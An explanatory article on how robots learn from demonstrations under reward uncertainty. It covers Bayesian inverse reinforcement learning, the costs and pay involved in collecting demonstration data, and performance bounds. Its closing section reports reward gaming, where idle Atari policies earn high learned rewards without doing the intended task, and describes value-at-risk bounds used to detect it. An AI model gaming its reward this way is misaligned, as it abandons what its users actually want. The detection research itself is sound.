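# When handling reward uncertainty better can replace more robot demonstrations

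## What demonstrations tell a robot and what they leave open

Learning from demonstration, also called imitation learning, is a family of methods for teaching a robot a task by showing it examples. A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task, either by steering the robot or with their own body. Engineers use demonstrations when a task is easier to show than to program, or when letting the robot practise by trial and error would be slow or dangerous. The recordings show what the person did but not what they wanted, and a handful of demonstrations is usually consistent with several explanations of what the person cares about. Those explanations can imply very different behaviour in situations that nobody demonstrated.

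When demonstrations leave the reward uncertain, one remedy is to collect more of them. Another is to consider every plausible reward function and choose behaviour that is acceptable under all of them. How far this caution can replace more data depends on what the demonstrations leave open.

### States, rewards and policies

Researchers usually describe a robot's task as a Markov decision process, a model with states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. States are the situations the robot can be in, and actions are its options in each. In one example from Brown's (2020) doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a state in chess is an arrangement of the pieces and the actions are the legal moves. In another, a mobile robot's state might include its coordinates and its distances to nearby obstacles, and its actions might be the torques on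 its wheels. The transition probabilities are the chances of reaching each possible next state after taking an action in the current one. The reward function scores states and actions by how much the person wants them; a chess program might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise.

A policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state. The total reward that a policy collects over a task is its return. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) write the return as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. Because chance affects where the robot ends up, the usual measure of a policy is its expected return, the average over possible outcomes. Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best possible policy under the same reward function.

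Most of this work builds the reward from features, which are measurable properties of a situation, such as being on a rug or the distance to a laptop. In the simplest form, the reward is a weighted sum, R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …, where each φ is a feature of state s and each weight w is how much the person likes or dislikes that feature. The return is the same weighted sum applied to feature totals over the whole task. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, point out that the features can be arbitrarily complicated functions of the state, so this form is less restrictive than it looks. Once someone has fixed the features, learning what a person wants means learning the weights.

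### A robot, a rug and a tiled detour

For example, a floor robot has to cross a room and can take either a detour over tiles or a shortcut across a rug. Counting time and energy, the detour has a return of −4. The shortcut has a return of −2 minus a penalty for driving on the rug. The robot does not know the penalty, which may be 0, 1, 5 or 20, depending on how much the owner cares about the rug. It has watched the demonstrator, often called the expert in the literature, take the detour.

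| Rug penalty | Cost of shortcut | Cost of detour | Cheaper route | Regret of shortcut | Regret of detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | shortcut | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | shortcut | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 7 | 4 | detour | 3 | 0 |
| 20 | 22 | 4 | detour | 18 | 0 |

If the expert always takes the route with the higher reward, the detour rules out penalties of 0 and 1 and fits 5 and 20 equally well. If the expert sometimes makes mistakes, 0 and 1 become less likely but remain possible, so the robot needs probabilities for all four penalties.

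Brown and colleagues compare a similar case, a vacuuming robot that encounters a floor pattern it has never seen, with a self-driving car that detects an unfamiliar object in its lane. They want the car to treat the object as a hazard but think the vacuum cleaner can be less cautious. The rug is a harder case than their floor pattern because, with a penalty of 20, a wrong shortcut can lose 18, while a needless detour wastes at most 2.

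### Copying actions or inferring a reward

Behavioural cloning is the more direct use of demonstrations. The engineer collects pairs of states and expert actions, picks a model such as a neural network, and trains it to match the expert's actions as closely as possible. This method uses no reward function. In the room with the rug, a well-trained clone takes the detour.

Behavior cloning is weak outside the recorded situations. Gammelli and colleagues describe how small errors carry a cloned policy into states that the expert rarely or never visited, where it makes larger errors and drifts further. This problem is called covariate shift. The standard fixes require more expert input. In one algorithm, DAgger, the robot runs its current policy, the expert supplies the right action for each state the robot reached, and the robot trains again on the enlarged dataset.

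Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from the observed behaviour, then computes a policy that does well under it. In the textbook's example, a robot has to drive across a city quickly. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at intersections the expert never reached. With IRL, the robot could learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and it can apply that preference on streets that are not in the recordings. A reward can also carry over to a different machine, whereas the expert's exact actions may suit only the expert's body.

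Brown distinguishes how the demonstrator acted from why, and a robot needs to learn the why if anyone is to judge its behaviour against the demonstrator's intentions. But IRL needs an assumption about how a person's choices relate to what the person wants, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that real human behaviour is far more complicated than the simple models in common use. IRL also faces an ambiguity that cloning avoids, because people can take the same actions for different reasons.

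### Why several rewards fit the same behaviour

Under the usual assumption of a competent expert, a reward function fits the demonstrations if no other policy would have earned more than the expert's. This test is weak. Gammelli and colleagues note that even a reward of zero everywhere passes, because it makes every policy equally good. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to every state's reward, leaves behaviour unchanged in any environment. They compare the choice of scale to counting in dollars or cents, so it doesn't need to be resolved. Problems arise when rewards agree in the recorded situations but disagree in others.

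Part of this ambiguity comes from having too few demonstrations. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) considers a robot arm that carries a coffee mug across a table. From a single demonstration, the robot could conclude that it should stay close to the person, keep away from the laptop, do both, or move in curves. Demonstrations with the person and the laptop in other places would help separate these readings, though the paper notes that such variety is costly to collect. In the rug example, one detour might have been a slip, but several in a row make that less likely, and penalties of 0 and 1 become less likely too.

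Other ambiguity remains however often a demonstration is repeated. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) emphasises that no number of demonstrations can distinguish two reward functions that induce exactly the same expert behaviour. An expert who never errs takes the detour whether the penalty is 5 or 20, so a hundred more crossings of the same room can't show which penalty is right. (If the expert errs, and errs less often when more is at stake, the error rate carries some information about the size of the penalty, but using it means trusting a particular model of human error.) A demonstration in a different room would distinguish the two if the tiled route there had a total penalty of 10. With a rug penalty of 5, the shortcut would total 7 and the expert should cross the rug; with a rug penalty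 of 20, it would total 22 and the expert should stay on the tiles.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) describe what demonstrations leave open as the set of rewards that remain possible. For each demonstrator, they keep only the rewards under which that person falls short of the best policy by no more than a stated amount, then take the rewards common to all demonstrators. Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set. The set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator spends enough time, relative to how imperfect they may be, on combinations of state and action that no earlier demonstrator visited. Another run over the same tiles adds no new combinations. A smaller set can still contain uninformative rewards, such as one that is equal everywhere.

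The demonstrator's attention affects what a robot can learn from demonstrations, as does the layout of the room. In an example from *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person teaching a robot to carry coffee concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and the cup passes the laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may care but have found three things too hard to control at once. The paper's model gives each feature its own rationality parameter, which measures how reliably the person's choices reflect that feature. When the laptop's parameter is near zero, the demonstrations are about equally probable under every possible weight on laptop distance. More demonstrations by an equally distracted person would not help the robot find the right weight, so the robot in the study asks for new ones made with the laptop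 in mind.

Skalse and colleagues observe that a user can tolerate ambiguity about the reward whenever all the rewards that fit the demonstrations lead to the same outcome. In the original room, the floor robot doesn't need to know where the penalty lies between 5 and 20, because the detour is right throughout that range. The textbook by Gammelli and colleagues gives a related result: if the robot's expected feature totals are within ε of the expert's, its return is within ε of the expert's for every set of weights whose overall size is at most 1. A robot that reproduces the detour therefore matches the expert whatever the penalty. The result assumes that the expert's feature totals are known for the same environment, so it doesn't help in the room where the tiled route costs 10, which the robot has never seen the expert cross.

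### Reward uncertainty and other kinds of uncertainty

Reward uncertainty means not knowing which of several reward functions is the true one. It is a form of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge and can shrink with more information.

Uncertainty that comes from chance in the world, called aleatoric uncertainty, is different because collecting more data does not reduce it. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026), a paper on predicting how a robot will move, gives wheel slip, gusts of wind and uneven terrain as sources. The floor robot's wheels, for example, may catch on the edge of the rug on one crossing and roll over it on the next.

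A robot can also be uncertain about how its own body and surroundings behave. The same paper traces this uncertainty, which is also epistemic, to motion models of the wrong form and to conditions that the training data barely cover. More data can reduce it, although gathering the data safely takes care. But the data come from driving, which does not reveal what the owner wants. The robot could learn everything about its grip on the rug by crossing it a thousand times and still not know how much the owner minds.

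Papers on cloned policies often measure another kind of uncertainty. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which studies policies that turn images and instructions into movements, treats epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about which actions the demonstrations imply in a given situation. A cloned policy can have low uncertainty about those actions and still contain no estimate of the rug penalty.

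These differences determine which methods apply. In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) found that earlier work on cautious robot learning had mostly guarded against unknown dynamics and taken the reward as given. Some imitation methods aim for caution by matching a careful expert's attitude to risk, but they address randomness in the transitions, and Javed and colleagues see no obvious way to adapt them to an unknown reward.

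### What "safe" means here

In this literature, a safe robot is one that avoids outcomes that are bad under the person's true reward, which the robot never observes. Brown says a safe algorithm should provide a measure of confidence in its output, so that users don't have to give many demonstrations and hope they are enough. Similarly, in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the robot computes a high-confidence bound on its regret under the true reward and uses it to judge whether it has seen enough demonstrations.

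Such a bound is weaker than a formal guarantee that nothing bad will happen, because it holds only with a stated probability, and only if the features include what matters to the person and the assumed model of the person's choices is roughly right. Skalse and Abate think it is unrealistic to expect an error-free model of human choice. Brown notes that even if the reward were known perfectly, the robot would still have to find a policy that performs safely under it.

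Suppose the robot has seen one detour and will see nothing more. It could plan as if the most likely penalty were the true one. It could also take all four penalties into account, as Javed and colleagues do when they hedge across candidate rewards without trying to identify the right one. What can the robot gain from the same demonstration by handling the uncertainty better?

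## What another demonstration costs

Handling reward uncertainty better is most valuable when another demonstration would be expensive. Recording another simple grasp in a laboratory can cost less than two dollars. But when a situation is dangerous or rare, or only one person can judge it, hired workers may be unable to provide a demonstration at any price.

### Four ways to record a demonstration

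In teleoperation, a person steers a real robot with a joystick, virtual-reality controller or similar device while the robot records its own movements and camera images. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) says the main benefit is that the data closely match what the robot can physically do, because they come from the robot itself. But every hour of data ties up a robot and a person, and the person often can't feel what the robot is touching. The Robot Report, a trade publication, describes operators who misjudge depth, move slowly and overcorrect, and robots that learn to do the same. These errors also make it harder to infer a reward, since an arm that swings wide because of a clumsy controller looks much like one avoiding something.

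In kinesthetic teaching, a person holds the robot's arm and moves it through the task instead of using a controller. Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, asked eight people to teach a robot to pick up a peg, touch a point with a probe and wrap a cable. Guiding the arm took 17 to 24 seconds per demonstration on average, depending on the task, compared with 26 to 65 seconds with a joystick and 38 to 75 with hand gestures. When the robot replayed the recordings, those made by guiding the arm succeeded most often for the probe (83%) and the cable (58%). Joystick recordings succeeded most often for the peg (99%, compared with 88% for arm guidance). For robots with fingered hands, the arm-guidance system in *DexDirect* (2026) produced 481 successful demonstrations in the time that two teleoperation systems produced 151 and 28.

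Moving an arm by hand is tiring and requires safe access to the robot. The robot may also have to replay each recording before anyone can train on it. In *How to Train Your Robots?*, Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) trained policies on 100 demonstrations per collection method for each of three tasks. Hand-guided data gave the best policies for opening a drawer and turning over a glass. It did worse at pressing a sanitiser pump, where replaying the arm's positions did not reliably reproduce the force. In a separate study with 12 students, most said they would choose teleoperation to collect data on a large scale. Mixing a few hand-guided demonstrations into teleoperated data raised performance by 20% on average over using a single method.

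A hand-held gripper also removes the need for a robot. The person uses a copy of the robot's gripper fitted with a camera and a position tracker, so they can record in any kitchen or workshop. But ordinary hand-held grippers pass little of the contact force to the person's hand, and *FOMI* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) links this to more failed attempts. The paper's scissor-shaped version raised collection efficiency by about 29% over the best alternative.

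Robot-free devices often collect demonstrations much faster than teleoperation. In *HuMI* (2026), experienced users recorded 60 valid demonstrations of drawing a sword from its sheath in 15 minutes, compared with 18 by teleoperation. In *Contact Imitation Interface* (2026), an operator picking up coins with the paper's device worked at 70% of bare-handed speed, while teleoperation produced no successful demonstrations. Each device's developers ran the comparison themselves, so the exact ratios may not hold for other tasks.

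Filming people at work with a camera on the head or chest is the easiest method to scale up. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that the start-up Memories.ai says it collected more than 1 million hours of such video in one month. Robot recordings are much scarcer. AgiBot World, a large open dataset from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, contains about a million recordings but only 2,976 hours, according to *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, a July 2026 newsletter article on the Chinese industry.

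Video does not capture force or touch, and a human hand moves differently from a robot's. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), an investigation for the Chinese site Huxiu, gives the example of a seamstress who judges by feel whether the cloth is aligned. A camera records her movements but not the pressure of her fingers. Robots can still learn skills from human video. Nvidia trained GR00T 2, a robot control model released in November 2026, on more than 400,000 hours of it, along with gripper and teleoperation data. The model's average progress on 72 tasks rose from 50% with no human video to 70% with all of it. Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Adopts New Training Data Model* describes an emerging mix of about 80% human data for initial training and 20% robot data for fine-tuning.

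### Pay, prices and the usable share

易 found that in November 2026, an hour of robot-free data sold for about 100 to 300 yuan in China, and an hour of teleoperated data for 500 to 1,000 yuan (roughly $75 to $150). Encord, a San Francisco start-up that employs people to steer robot arms, charges up to $1,000 an hour, according to the Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job*.

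The people who make the recordings earn far less. On one Chinese platform, 易 found base pay of 20 yuan per approved hour, or up to 45 with bonuses. The reporter tried the work and filmed about 30 minutes of chores such as wiping tables. A little over 20 minutes were approved, which earned less than 10 yuan, while renting the camera cost at least 19 yuan a day. Rest of World interviewed a woman in Shandong who films her housework for 20 yuan ($3) an hour, and an AFP report, *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* (2026), quotes a woman in Chennai who gets 250 rupees. humanoid.guide's *Gig Workforce Emerges to Train Humanoid Robots* puts pay at about $15 an hour for contractors in more than 50 countries, a figure that comes from MIT Technology Review.

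Equipment ranges from a camera to a humanoid robot. In *Building a robotics research setup that lives next to my desk*, Plappert (2026) priced a teleoperated arm with two cameras at under €5,000, excluding tax and computing. The Chinese manufacturer Leju sold 577 humanoids in 2025 at an average of 308,100 yuan each, according to its stock-market filing, cited in *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*.

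Someone then has to clean and label the footage, and sometimes reconstruct hand positions. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) puts the cost of this work at 500 to 700 yuan per hour of footage, against about 100 yuan for filming. Those numbers come from one unnamed expert who spoke to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

Estimates of the usable share vary even more. 高 (2026), in *给人形机器人当老师，撑起一个百亿市场*, reports that less than 30% of crowdsourced data is usable. One Chinese company raised its usable share from an industry norm of 30–50% to about 80% by sending staff to the recording sites and checking the data in three stages. A vendor in the same article claims 93–95% for trained workers using simple head cameras. The estimates differ partly because the parties count different things. 易 points out that the hours a worker records, the platform approves and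 the customer finally accepts are often three different totals.

In 钛媒体's *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”*, a collection of interviews from October 2026, a team leader describes losing several hundred hours of data to one wrong setting. Another interviewee earned 120 yuan for an eight-hour shift that had to yield at least three accepted hours of data, so the employer paid up to 40 yuan in wages alone for each accepted hour.

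### The cost of one usable demonstration

These pieces combine into a simple formula for the cost of one usable demonstration:

C = (o + r + s) / (n × u) + p

Here o, r and s are the hourly costs of the operator, the robot and the site. The number of demonstrations per hour is n, the usable fraction is u, and the cost of processing one usable demonstration is p.

*AutoDex* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured both n and u in the same trials. Operators spent 9.3 hours on 500 attempts to grasp household objects with a teleoperated robot hand, and 71.7% succeeded. The example below combines those results with Chinese wages and equipment prices.

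| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (o) | 26 yuan an hour | Top of the 21–26 yuan range in *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* |
| Robot (r) | 35 yuan an hour | Leju's 308,100 yuan, assuming a three-year life and eight hours' use every day |
| Site (s) | 20 yuan an hour | Assumption |
| Demonstrations per hour (n) | 54 | Choi and colleagues: 500 in 9.3 operator-hours |
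| Usable fraction (u) | 0.717 | Choi and colleagues: share of successful grasps |
| Processing (p) | 10 yuan | EconoTimes: 600 yuan per hour of footage, assuming a one-minute recording |

The result is 81 / (54 × 0.717) + 10, or about 12 yuan. Recording accounts for about 2 yuan of this and processing, the least certain input, for the other 10. The processing estimate is also for video of people. A robot that logs its own joint positions may need much less processing, which would bring the total closer to 2 yuan.

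Idle time, however, raises the cost. The 500 grasps took 28.4 hours including idle time, and if the operator, robot and site are paid for throughout, the recording cost triples to about 6 yuan per grasp. Idle time matters even more in a data factory. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* calculates from press accounts of AgiBot's facility that a busy station produced 36 minutes of data a day, while the average robot produced 6.6 minutes. Labour and the robot together then cost 740 to 890 yuan per hour of data at the busy station and roughly 4,000 to 4,800 yuan at the average rate. The press accounts partly conflict, but even the lower range uses up most of the selling price.

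The formula describes a process that is already running. *SuperSuit* (2026), a paper on a wearable recording system, counts resets and failed attempts in its collection rate but leaves out about 10 minutes of calibration for each hardware configuration and about 3 minutes whenever the workspace or operator changes. This preparation time hardly matters to a company recording thousands of hours, but a robot inferring a reward may need only one more demonstration, in a room it has not seen. At 81 yuan an hour, 13 minutes of preparation would cost about 18 yuan, more than the demonstration itself.

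A usable recording can also be uninformative. More crossings of the floor robot's original room would pass every quality check without narrowing down the rug penalty. An informative demonstration needs a different room, so collecting one also means getting the robot, the owner and a rug there.

### Costs that money does not capture

Some situations are too dangerous to demonstrate. To show a robot how to recover when a pan of hot oil slips, someone would have to let the pan slip. Even milder tasks can be risky. Vanc and colleagues' tasks involved only a peg, a probe and a cable, but they judged about 4% of their 168 demonstrations unsafe to replay because the robot could have damaged itself or the equipment.

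Quality control then removes many of the mishaps that do occur. An Encord operator who pours coffee with robot arms for up to eight hours a day told the Miami Herald that he deletes the recording whenever he spills: "Typically, we don't want any mistakes." A robot trained on his recordings therefore gets no examples of how to respond to a spill.

Experts can be scarce because a task takes skill or because it depends on knowing what a particular person wants. The operators in *HuMI*, for example, each had more than ten hours of practice on their system before the comparison began. A hired operator can supply a thousand crossings of a room for a modest wage, but only the owner knows how much they mind wheels on the rug. Low wages in the data industry therefore reduce the cost of demonstrating skills but not the cost of learning one household's preferences.

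Hired demonstrators also follow their employers' rules. One worker in the 钛媒体 interviews had to keep changing clothes, rooms and folding methods because the company wanted variety. A robot that treated those recordings as evidence of what people want could mistakenly conclude that people prefer to fold shirts in a different room each time.

Fatigue and habit also affect the demonstrations. Workers in the same interviews describe sore necks, dizziness from headsets and colleagues who quit within weeks. One operator sometimes closed the robot's gripper on nothing without noticing, and the trained robot's gripper later twitched in the same way. 高 reports that data collectors used to blow on their tea before drinking, and the robot learned to pause before every cup. Such habits are worse for reward inference than random slips. A model that allows for occasional mistakes can average out slips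 over several demonstrations, but a habit that appears in every recording looks like something the person wants. Home users, who have no supervisor and little practice, are likely to be even less consistent.

Recording in real homes and workplaces also raises privacy problems. Shao notes that head cameras can capture co-workers and passers-by, who may never have agreed to be recorded. Rest of World describes a man in Beijing who paid 149 yuan for a three-hour cleaning visit by a robot and a housekeeper. The housekeeper did most of the chores, and the robot was there mainly to collect data from his home. He was comfortable with that, but other people may not be, and the homes and rooms they keep private will be missing from the data.

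Rare events are expensive to record because most footage doesn't contain them. If something happens once in a thousand hours of ordinary housework, filming it by chance would take a thousand hours on average, or 100,000 to 300,000 yuan at the robot-free prices above. More of the same footage doesn't help. The roboticist Li Zhongyu told 易 that a clip repeated 100,000 times may total 100,000 hours but adds little information. Staging the event is cheaper if it can be done safely and someone has thought of it in advance.

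### Simulated and generated demonstrations

Simulation avoids the danger and most of the labour, because the robot can fail any number of times in a virtual room. But an engineer at a robotics start-up told 高 that simulated friction, deformation and lighting differ from reality, and that models trained only in simulation do badly on real machines. Some companies report better results. Galbot, a Chinese robot maker, says it trained robots entirely in simulation to fold clothes, with a 100% success rate, according to Gasgoo's *Galbot's Cang Yu*.

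Choi and colleagues tried two kinds of robot grasps in new scenes. Grasps that had passed only computer checks succeeded 34% of the time, while those that had also worked on a real robot succeeded 76% of the time.

Other systems convert or multiply real demonstrations. *RoboPaint* (2026) turns recordings of people into data for a robot. For picking up and placing objects, teleoperation took 2.57 times as long as recording people directly. For more complicated tasks such as folding clothes, it took up to 5.33 times as long. *ExoGS* (2026) recreates real demonstrations in simulation, generates more data there and brings the result back to a real robot.

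Human video can also reduce how many robot demonstrations a new task needs. EconoTimes describes EgoScale, a project that trained a model on 20,854 hours of first-person video. The robot then folded shirts with up to 88% success after one robot demonstration of that task. But the researchers had first trained the model on matched recordings of people and robots doing the same things, so human video alone did not produce that result.

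These methods multiply examples of how to do a task. They don't add evidence about what the person wants, though they can appear to. Suppose software copies the floor robot's one detour into a thousand virtual rooms, including the room where the tiled route costs 10. A real detour there would be evidence of a rug penalty of 20, but the owner never made that choice; the software assumed it. A robot that counted the copies as real demonstrations would become confident about the penalty for no good reason.

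### The robot's own practice

A robot can also collect data by practising on its own. In Choi and colleagues' system, a computer proposes grasps, and the robot tries them and then puts the object back in a new position. Collecting 500 trials this way took 10.3 hours but only 0.2 hours of human attention, compared with 9.3 hours for teleoperation. The robot's grasps succeeded less often than the operators' (50.7% against 71.7%), but the failures were also useful as examples of grasps to avoid.

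The saving depends on a test the researchers wrote in advance. A grasp counts as a success if the object stays at least 5 centimetres above its starting height for 3 seconds. For lifting, this is a good measure of what people want, and a computer can check it from camera images. It does not check whether the robot squeezed a paper cup out of shape or tilted a full mug. If the owner cares about those things, someone has to add them to the test.

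The floor robot could learn from practice how much time and energy each route takes, but it would learn the rug penalty only if the owner scored the crossings. Those scores would be new information from the owner, and collecting them would take the owner's time, just as another demonstration would.

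## Working out which rewards fit the demonstrations

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning assigns a probability to every possible reward function and updates those probabilities as demonstrations arrive. The updated probabilities are called the reward posterior. Ramachandran and Amir introduced the method in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007).

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

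The calculation starts with a prior, which is the probability of each possible reward before the robot has seen any demonstrations. An engineer with no other knowledge can treat all rewards within some range as equally likely. Ramachandran and Amir suggest other priors for tasks with a known structure. If most situations probably don't matter to the person, the prior can give more probability to rewards near zero. If the task is to reach a goal, it can give more probability to rewards that are high in a few situations and low in the rest.

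The likelihood is the probability that the person would have acted as they did if a given reward were the true one. The standard rule, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q is the action's value (the return from taking it and then behaving as well as possible under that reward) and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at a high β they almost always choose the best action. In between, they make mistakes that lose a little return more often than mistakes that lose a lot. The rule treats choices as independent once the reward is fixed, so the likelihood of several demonstrations is the product of the likelihoods of the individual choices.

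To get the posterior, the robot multiplies each reward's prior by its likelihood, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

For the floor robot, the detour has a return of −4 and the shortcut has a return of −2 − p, where p is the rug penalty. If each crossing counts as one choice between the two routes, the probability that the demonstrator takes the detour is

exp(−4β) / (exp(−4β) + exp(−(2 + p)β))

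The table shows the results for β = 1 and equal priors of 0.25.

| Rug penalty | Probability of taking the detour | Posterior after one detour | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.051 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.115 | 0.036 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.953 | 0.407 | 0.455 | 0.458 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.427 | 0.502 | 0.530 |

Three detours almost rule out penalties of 0 and 1, but they barely separate 5 from 20, because a demonstrator with either penalty would take the detour at least 95% of the time. The demonstrator would have to take the detour 61 times in a row before the probability of a penalty of 20 passed 0.95. In the room where the tiled route costs 10, a demonstrator with a penalty of 5 would take the tiled detour only about 5% of the time. One detour in that room would therefore raise the probability of 20 to 0.96, from 0.43 after one detour in the original room.

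The posterior also depends on β, which the engineer usually has to choose in advance. With β = 10, one detour gives penalties of 5 and 20 a probability of 0.50 each and almost rules out the other two. With β = 0.1, the same detour gives the four penalties probabilities of 0.19, 0.20, 0.24 and 0.36. A wrong β makes the robot too sure or not sure enough about the penalty.

A robot with a posterior over rewards can still be incautious. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a robot can minimise its expected regret by planning with the average reward under the posterior. After one detour the average rug penalty is about 10.7, so this robot would take the detour too. But averaging weights a severe penalty by its probability, so the robot will accept a small chance of a very bad outcome if the likely gain is large enough.

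### Sampling, and why it is slow

Four penalties are easy to list, but a real reward may have dozens of weights, each of which can take any value. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) handles this by wandering through the possible rewards in such a way that it visits each region as often as its posterior probability warrants. The visited rewards then serve as samples from the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir's version, PolicyWalk, works as follows:

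1. Start from a random reward function and compute the best policy for it.
2. Change the reward slightly to get a candidate.
3. Compare the posterior probabilities of the candidate and the current reward. If the candidate's is higher, move to it. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
4. Record the current reward and repeat.

In the rug example after one detour, if the chain were at a penalty of 5, the algorithm would accept a proposed move to 1 with probability 28% (0.115 / 0.407). It uses only this ratio, so it never has to add up probabilities over all rewards.

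Calculating the value Q in the likelihood takes the most computation. Q depends on the best possible behaviour after the action, which depends on the reward, so the robot may have to solve its planning problem again for each candidate reward. PolicyWalk saves some of this work by starting from the previous policy, since a small change in the reward usually changes the best policy only a little.

Computing time still grows quickly with the size of the problem. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) timed PolicyWalk on small gridworlds, which are simulated boards on which an agent moves from square to square. Because successive samples in a chain resemble each other, the researchers measured the time per effective sample, which is the time needed to gain as much information as one independent sample would give. This time was 0.86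 seconds with 9 squares, 9 seconds with 36 and 246 seconds with 144.

ValueWalk reverses the calculation by sampling the action values first and deriving the reward from them. The reward for an action is its value minus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, so computing it takes simple arithmetic instead of a new round of planning. On a board with 144 squares, ValueWalk needed 0.77 seconds per effective sample, and on the smallest board its samples matched PolicyWalk's.

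The samples also showed how rewards can depend on each other. In the smallest gridworld, the expert walked around a hazard to a corner where the task ended. Under the posterior, the corner's reward could be positive or slightly negative, because the expert might have been heading for something good or getting away from something bad. But it could be negative only if other squares had negative rewards too. A robot that stored a separate range for each square would lose this connection.

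ValueWalk remains slow on larger problems. On three simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, it took 2 to 19 hours, while AVRIL, an approximate method that Chan and van der Schaar published in 2021, took 1 to 5 minutes. But ValueWalk needed fewer demonstrations than AVRIL to come close to the expert's performance, so extra computing replaced some data in these tasks. Bajgar and colleagues think this is because AVRIL keeps only one best guess of the action values, while ValueWalk keeps the uncertainty about them.

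Waiting hours for a posterior is a particular problem for a robot that asks for demonstrations one at a time. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the researchers restarted the sampling from scratch after every new demonstration. They also tried Chan and van der Schaar's faster approach, but its uncertainty estimates were too unreliable for choosing which demonstration to ask for.

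### Learning from ranked demonstrations

In 2020 a different kind of evidence made it possible to avoid planning altogether. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, gave their algorithm demonstrations of varying quality together with rankings of which were better. The algorithm, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), sets the probability that demonstration B ranks above demonstration A to

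exp(βR(B)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B)))

where R is the total reward over the recording. The robot only has to add up rewards along recordings it already has, so it doesn't need to know what the best policy would do.

Fixing the features before sampling also saves time. In tests on Atari games, a neural network first learned 64 features from the screens. It trained on the rankings and on tasks that need no labels, such as predicting how far apart in time two screens were. Brown and colleagues then froze the network and treated the reward as a weighted sum of its features, so the sampler had only 64 weights to vary. With 12 demonstrations, which form 66 pairs, the sampler produced 100,000 reward samples in about five minutes on a laptop. Standard Bayesian IRL would have needed more than ten hours on a graphics processor to produce one sample.

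Agents trained on the average of the sampled rewards beat the best demonstration in all five games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, the best demonstration scored 32 and the agent averaged 391. Agents trained on the single most probable reward scored about the same in most games, but in the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on the average reward scored 488 and the one trained on the most probable reward scored 135. Both agents learned from the same demonstrations, so the difference came from how they used the posterior.

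Bayesian REX, however, depends on rankings. On small gridworlds, ordinary Bayesian IRL did better when the demonstrations were all optimal and unranked. With 30 such demonstrations, its average loss was 0.006, compared with 0.034 for Bayesian REX using automatically generated rankings. With 30 ranked runs of random behaviour, Bayesian REX had a loss of 0.006 and ordinary Bayesian IRL 3.158. With only two ranked runs, Bayesian REX's loss was about 1.8, because two runs provide only one comparison. The Atari experiments took their rankings from the true game scores, so they did not test how well the method handles inconsistent human rankings.

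### Performance bounds and reward gaming

The samples from Bayesian REX can also show how risky a policy is. Brown and colleagues ran each policy 100 times, averaged its feature totals and multiplied them by every sampled set of reward weights, which gave one predicted return per set. They then took the 5th percentile of these returns, called the value at risk (VaR). If the posterior is right, the policy's true return has a 95% chance of being at least that high.

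They used this bound to look for reward gaming, in which a policy earns a high learned reward without doing what the person wanted. In several Atari games, a player who does nothing survives for a very long time. If the learned reward is slightly positive for every moment of survival, doing nothing earns a high total. The table compares this idle policy with the strongest of four partly trained policies.

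| Game | Policy | True score | Predicted average return | Predicted return at the 5% mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Partly trained | 2,586.7 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider | Idle | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout | Partly trained | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Breakout | Idle | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Seaquest | Partly trained | 887.6 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest | Idle | 0 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 |

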